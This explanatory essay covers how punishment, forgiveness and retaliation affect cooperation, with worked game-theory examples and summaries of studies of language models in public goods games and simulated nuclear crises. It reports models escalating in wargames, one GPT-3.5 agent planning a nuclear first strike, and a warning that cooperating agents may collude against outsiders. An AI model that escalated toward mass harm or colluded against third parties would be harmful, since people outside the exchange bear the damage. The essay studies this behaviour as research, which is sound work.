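A disposition to punish can help or harm a group, whether an agent learned it from human text or from training among other agents. Punishment helps when it reduces the target's payoff by more than cheating raises it, falls on the right target, gives the target something to learn from, and then stops. When one of these conditions is missing, the group can easily end up worse off than with no punishment. Stopping is often the hardest part, because a target that can retaliate may respond to a fine with a larger one.

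### What useful punishment requires

A fine that is slightly too small can be worse than no fine. In the earlier public goods game, a lone free rider gained 12 tokens, so deterring him took five deduction points, which removed 15. Three points remove only 9, so he keeps free riding. The punishers pay 3 tokens and he loses 9, which leaves the group 12 tokens worse off every round than it would be without the fine.

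| Response to the free rider | Group total over ten rounds |
|---|---|
| No punishment | 1,160 |
| Three points every round | 1,040 |
| Five points once, after which he contributes | 1,248 |

The chance of punishment matters as much as its size. If the others fine him only half the time, each fine has to take more than 24 tokens to deter him. The effect of punishment therefore depends on how many people already cooperate. *Punishment in Public Goods games leads to meta-stable phase transitions and hysteresis* (Hintze and Adami, 2012) shows this for large populations that play in random groups.

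Suppose each group has five players, each contributor puts in 1 unit, and the game triples the pot and shares it equally. A contributor gets back 0.6 of her own unit and so loses 0.4. Suppose also that all cooperators punish. A defector loses 0.8 if everyone else in the group is a punisher, and a punisher pays 0.2 if everyone else is a defector, with both amounts shrinking in proportion when there are fewer of them. Cooperators then do better than defectors when

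0.8 × share of cooperators − 0.2 × share of defectors > 0.4

Fines protect cooperation when more than 60 percent of the population cooperates, but the same fines fail to establish it when it is rare. Punishing even makes it harder for a few cooperators to spread among defectors. Cooperators who don't punish can spread if the multiplier is above 5, but those who give up some of their own payoff to punish nearly everyone they meet need a multiplier above 6. Hintze and Adami's simulations of 1,024 evolving players agreed with their theory, though they did not test it on people.

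Poor targeting weakens punishment because contributors then have less to gain by contributing. With a fine of 15 tokens and a gain of 12 from free riding, contributing pays only if

15 × (chance that a free rider pays the fine − chance that a contributor pays it) > 12

For fines to deter free riding, a free rider's chance of being fined must exceed a contributor's by more than 0.8. Even if every free rider is fined, contributors must be fined less than one time in five. A fine of 30 tokens lowers the required difference to 0.4, but each mistaken fine then destroys twice as much. Larger fines would not help the small Qwen models that mainly fined generous players, because they would give players more reason to contribute less.

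A target can learn from a fine only if it has information about the loss and the reason for it, and can still choose what to do. A program that always defects can't learn from a fine, and neither can a language model whose prompt omits earlier rounds. Bystanders may still learn that free riders get fined. If no one learns from the fine, the punisher's money is wasted, and models that largely ignore the price of punishing may keep wasting it.

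Punishment also has to end once the target reforms, because otherwise the target has no relief to gain by reforming. The harshest strategy in the repeated prisoner's dilemma is the grim trigger, which cooperates until the partner defects once and then defects forever. It is a powerful threat when neither player makes mistakes. But if two players using it each make the wrong move by accident in 1 percent of rounds, the first accident comes after about 50 rounds on average, and from then on they cooperate only by accident.

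### One mistake between two tit-for-tat players

A single accidental defection can start lasting retaliation between two players using tit for tat, even though the strategy answers each defection with just one. Suppose Ana and Ben both play it and Ana defects by accident. Ben defects in the next round, while Ana copies his earlier cooperation. They then alternate roles each round until another accident. With the payoffs from Akata and colleagues' version of the game, each earns 10 and 0 in alternate rounds, an average of 5 points a round. That is less than the 8 they would each earn from steady cooperation, and no better than if both always defected.

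A second accident may restore cooperation or lead to mutual defection. To find the long-run result, let p be the chance that each player cooperates and e the chance of an error. A player cooperates after copying a cooperative move correctly or after miscopying a defection:

new p = (1 − e) × p + e × (1 − p)

The cooperation rate p falls toward one half however rare the errors are, but it falls more slowly when they are rarer. With an error rate of 1 percent, cooperation drops to about 75 percent after 34 rounds and 57 percent after 100.

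Occasional forgiveness repairs this. If each player intends to cooperate with probability g after a defection, the long-run rate of cooperation is

p = (e + g × (1 − 2e)) / (2e + g × (1 − 2e))

With errors still at 1 percent, forgiving one defection in ten raises cooperation from 50 to about 92 percent, and forgiving one in three raises it to 97 percent. Too much forgiveness lets a partner gain by always defecting. Such a partner earns 10 points when forgiven and 5 otherwise, an average of 5 + 5g, where g is the share of defections forgiven. This is less than the 8 points from cooperating as long as g is below 0.6, so forgiving a third of defections is safe in a long game.

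Current models may forgive too little. Claude Opus 4.6 rarely cooperated right after a defection in Affonso's games, and two players with its response rates would eventually cooperate only about 38 percent of the time. This projection is rough because it combines rates from many different games and assumes that the model reacts only to the last move.

### When each reply is larger than the last

In many disputes, each side also chooses how hard to hit back. Suppose one side does 10 units of harm and each side then answers with k times the harm it has just received. After n acts of harm, the total is

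10 × (1 − kⁿ) / (1 − k)

for any k other than 1.

| k | Total after 10 acts | Total after 20 acts | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 44.6 | 49.4 | 50 |
| 1 | 100 | 200 | None |
| 1.1 | 159.4 | 572.7 | None |

Overestimating harm can turn a dispute that would have died out into one that grows. A side that means to return 80 percent of the harm it suffered, but overestimates that harm by 40 percent, returns 112 percent of the actual harm.

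People make this kind of error even when they are not angry. In *Two Eyes for an Eye*, Shergill, Bays, Frith and Wolpert (2003) had pairs of people take turns pressing on each other's finger, with instructions to match the force they had just felt. The force rose by an average of 38 percent per turn. The researchers attribute this to the brain predicting and dampening the sensations we cause ourselves, which makes our own push feel weaker than it is. At that rate, ten acts starting at 10 units would total about 630 units. A software agent could make a similar error if it sees all the damage it suffers but only part of the damage it does.

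Counter-punishment can also undermine cooperation by deterring punishers. In *Punishment and Counter-Punishment in Public Good Games*, Nikiforakis (2008) added a stage in which players could retaliate against those who had fined them, and they did so for about a quarter of all punishments. Cooperators became less willing to fine free riders, cooperation broke down, and groups earned less than groups that had no punishment. The standard experiments prevent most retaliation by hiding who imposed each fine, which may be one reason punishment works so well in them. AI agents that can identify one another would lack that protection.

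Punishers may earn less even without a feud. In *Winners Don't Punish* (2008), Dreber, Rand, Fudenberg and Nowak let people in a repeated prisoner's dilemma cooperate, defect, or pay 1 unit to take 4 from their partner. The option to punish increased cooperation but not average earnings, and the people who earned the most punished the least. This correlation doesn't show that punishing lowered their earnings, because people with uncooperative partners have more reason to punish and would earn less anyway.

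The games were also short, averaging four rounds, because each round had a three-in-four chance of being followed by another. Later that year, Gächter, Renner and Sefton reported in *The Long-Run Benefits of Punishment* that groups playing a public goods game for 50 rounds earned more with punishment than without it. After the early rounds they rarely needed to fine anyone, so they kept most of the gains from cooperating. The two results are compatible if punishment lowers earnings at first and raises them later.

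### Language models in simulated crises

In wargames, language models can do one another far more harm than a fine does. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes an early example with eight simulated nations, all run by the same model. Every day for 14 days, each nation chose from 27 actions ranging from peace talks to nuclear strikes. The models tested, all now several generations old, were GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2.0, Llama-2-Chat and GPT-4-Base, which had no assistant training.

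Rivera and colleagues gave each action a score, from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for a nuclear strike. All five models escalated at first, and none showed a statistically significant de-escalation over the 14 days. Some simulations began after one nation had invaded another or launched a cyberattack. If the models were mainly retaliating, those simulations should have been much more violent than the neutral ones.

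| Average escalation score | Neutral start | After an invasion | After a cyberattack |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.8 | 11.8 | 11.8 |
| GPT-3.5 | 20.9 | 21.9 | 17.8 |
| Claude 2.0 | 4.8 | 6.7 | 3.4 |
| Llama-2-Chat | 4.4 | 5.5 | 5.8 |
| GPT-4-Base | 19.1 | 20.0 | 17.6 |

Starting with an invasion raised average escalation scores by only one or two points, and three of the five models scored lower after a cyberattack than after a neutral start. The averages cover all eight nations, so they could hide a strong response from the nation that was attacked. But most of the escalation happened without an initial attack. One GPT-3.5 agent planned a nuclear first strike to remove a rival's new nuclear weapons.

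Some escalation may also come from randomness in the models' choices. Random choices raise the average escalation score because severe actions add up to 60 points while peaceful ones subtract only 2. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, reran the neutral scenario with Mistral-7B, a small open-weight model. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.01 reduced the average score by 48 percent, and asking the model to think about de-escalation before acting reduced it by 57 percent. They conclude that calls to restrict such models in national security are premature, but results from one small model are weak evidence about other models.

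In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, both sides forecast the other's move, announced an intention and then chose an action that could differ from it. The 30 options ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war, and no model ever chose any of the eight that were concessions. The rival de-escalated after only 25 percent of 268 nuclear-level actions, which included alerts and threats as well as strikes.

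Strategy explains more of this escalation than retaliation does, although it resembles retaliation. The side that escalated further gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a large enough lead won the game. A model trying only to win therefore had a reason to escalate further than its rival, whether or not the rival had harmed it. The prompts also described leaders who worried about credibility or prestige. One Claude agent escalated to deter future challengers, reasoning that otherwise "every rival worldwide will see that sustained pressure can defeat my resolve".

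GPT-5.2's response to deadlines also suggests that its escalation was strategic. In games without a deadline, its median peak escalation was 175 on a scale up to 1,000, and it lost all four of its games against other models. In games with one, the median peak was 900 and it won six out of eight. A deadline gives a losing player a reason to gamble but no extra reason to retaliate. Payne cautions that each deadline belonged to a particular scenario, so other features of those scenarios may have contributed.

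The 25 percent figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often rivals de-escalated after milder actions. Both sides also moved at the same time, so a rival that escalated after a nuclear threat might have been about to do so anyway. Payne's simulated accidents could provide a better test. The program sometimes raised a nuclear-level action by one to three steps, and only the side that had acted was told that this was unintended. Researchers could compare the rival's next move after an accident with its next move when the same choice was carried out as intended. The difference would show how the rival responds to additional harm. If researchers also told some rivals about the accident, a model that was retaliating should become milder, while one playing only for territory would have much less reason to.

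The design of *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) offers another way to test for retaliation. Only one of two nations has nuclear weapons, and launching them ends the game, so the rival cannot strike back. Nine models face the same decision after the same nine rounds. Researchers could make the rival peaceful in some versions of those rounds and violent in others. A model that launched equally often in both would not be retaliating. Such tests would be most useful on current models, since OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all replaced the ones Payne studied.

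### Talk, contracts and mediators

Agents can sometimes cooperate without punishing one another. The simplest alternative is to let them talk, which works well when they mainly need to coordinate. *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (Madmoun and Lahlou, 2025) tested this with a stag hunt, in which everyone does best by hunting a stag together, but an agent that tries it without the others does badly. In groups of Mixtral-8x22B, Qwen2.5-72B, Llama-3.3-70B and DeepSeek-V3, a single word from each agent raised cooperation from 0 to 96.7 percent.

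Talk worked less well in a public goods game with punishment. With a multiplier of 1.6, talk raised contributions from 48 to 71 percent of the endowment but lowered average earnings from 184.4 to 127.5 tokens. Since every contribution increases the group's total, the drop must have come from more punishment, which cost each agent at least 57 more tokens on average. Madmoun and Lahlou think agents who announced cooperative intentions became targets. Agents may also have punished each other for breaking promises.

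With a multiplier of 4, talk raised contributions to 100 percent, and earnings rose too. But in a group of four, that multiplier returns each contributed token in full to the agent that gave it, so agents lose nothing by contributing and the game is no longer a social dilemma.

Contracts can change the payoffs in a real dilemma. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, use a prisoner's dilemma in which both players earn 2 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 3 and the cooperator earns 0. If the players agree in advance that a lone defector must pay the cooperator 2, defecting against a cooperator earns 1 instead of 3, and cooperating with a defector earns 2 instead of 0. Cooperating is then better whatever the other player does. This penalty goes to the victim, whereas with a fine, no one receives what both sides lose.

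A mediator chooses on behalf of any player who delegates to it. It announces in advance that it will cooperate for both players if both delegate, and defect for the one who delegates if the other doesn't. A player who delegates therefore can't end up cooperating alone, and a player who refuses gives up the gains from mutual cooperation.

Tewolde and colleagues compared these arrangements with repetition and reputation across four social dilemmas. They tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning, GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B, and instructed each model to maximise its own points. In the table, 0 is the payoff if everyone defects and 1 is the payoff if everyone cooperates. The last column shows the result after a simulation in which the more successful models became more common.

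| Arrangement | Equal mix of models | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Reputation | 0.23–0.32 | – |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Contracts lose nearly all their advantage over repetition after selection, so that advantage matters most where capable and less capable models mix. GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often failed to delegate to a mediator even when delegating was the better choice.

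Reputation did poorly partly because an agent that punishes a known defector by defecting gets a defection on its own record, which makes it hard to tell from a cheat. The version that also showed whom past partners had played and how those partners had behaved should have helped distinguish the two, but it had the lower score in the table. The models also cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no record, so a good reputation earned little reward.

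The comparison doesn't show that contracts work better than costly punishment, because none of the four arrangements lets an agent pay to fine another. *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (2026) adds sanctions and a judicial mechanism in a simulated marketplace, which is closer to the comparison needed. Contracts also require someone to enforce them and something the players can transfer. Tewolde and colleagues warn that better cooperation can mean collusion against outsiders, as when pricing algorithms use price wars to keep prices high.

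### Making conflict less destructive

Even when nobody can enforce a settlement, agents might agree to limit the damage if bargaining fails. The Center on Long-Term Risk studies safe Pareto improvements, which are changes to how agents bargain that leave all of them better off whatever their original strategies were. Agents can make these changes without first agreeing on a fair division.

One proposal is for agents to simulate a conflict instead of fighting it. Suppose two agents each demand 60 percent of a resource worth 100. A war would destroy 40 and give each agent an even chance of taking the remaining 60, so each can expect 30 from fighting. If they simulate the war and let the winner take the whole resource, each can expect 50. Neither agent becomes easier to exploit, because neither has lowered its demand.

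Another proposal is for an agent to give its successor a surrogate goal, a new and harmless goal that the successor cares about slightly more than what the original agent values. Anyone who wants to threaten the successor then has a reason to target the surrogate goal. The successor concedes as much as it would have before, but carrying out the threat does not harm what the original agent values.

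Agents may still refuse such an agreement because a rival might demand more if conflict becomes less harmful, much as insured drivers might take more risks. An agent could join only if the other side will demand no more than it would have without the agreement, but it would need a way to verify what the other side would have demanded. The agents may also favour different improvements, or make early binding commitments that rule those improvements out. The Center finds that current models mostly reason poorly about these ideas. Its agenda includes plans to test them but no evidence yet that agents would adopt them.

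### Can others exploit an agent that never punishes?

An agent that never responds to harm is easy to exploit. In the open-ended games, Payne's GPT-5.2 agents had more nuclear power than their opponents, but the opponents learned that they would not use it and kept escalating. The same restraint worked well when both sides showed it: two copies of GPT-5.2 played 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling, while a game between two Claude agents ended in a knockout on turn 7. These were single games in different scenarios, but they suggest why a developer might hesitate to release a restrained agent among aggressive ones.

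An agent with a single partner can protect itself from exploitation without costly punishment by ceasing to cooperate. In a group, this also hurts the members who cooperate. If a contributor withdraws her 20 tokens from the earlier public goods game, she gains 12 and each of the other three players loses 8, including the two who contributed. Fining the free rider also costs her something, but it takes nothing from the other two contributors.

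With these numbers, a punishment can also deter free riding without provoking further retaliation. The free rider gains 12 tokens while the other three lose 24 in total, so a fine of 15 exceeds his gain but is only about 0.6 times the harm he did. There is room for such a fine in any social dilemma where one agent's cheating harms the others more than it benefits the cheat. But if one contributor imposes the whole fine, she takes 15 tokens from him after losing only 8, which he may see as an escalation. If the three contributors instead buy two, two and one punishment points, each takes at most 6 tokens, which is less than the 8 she lost.
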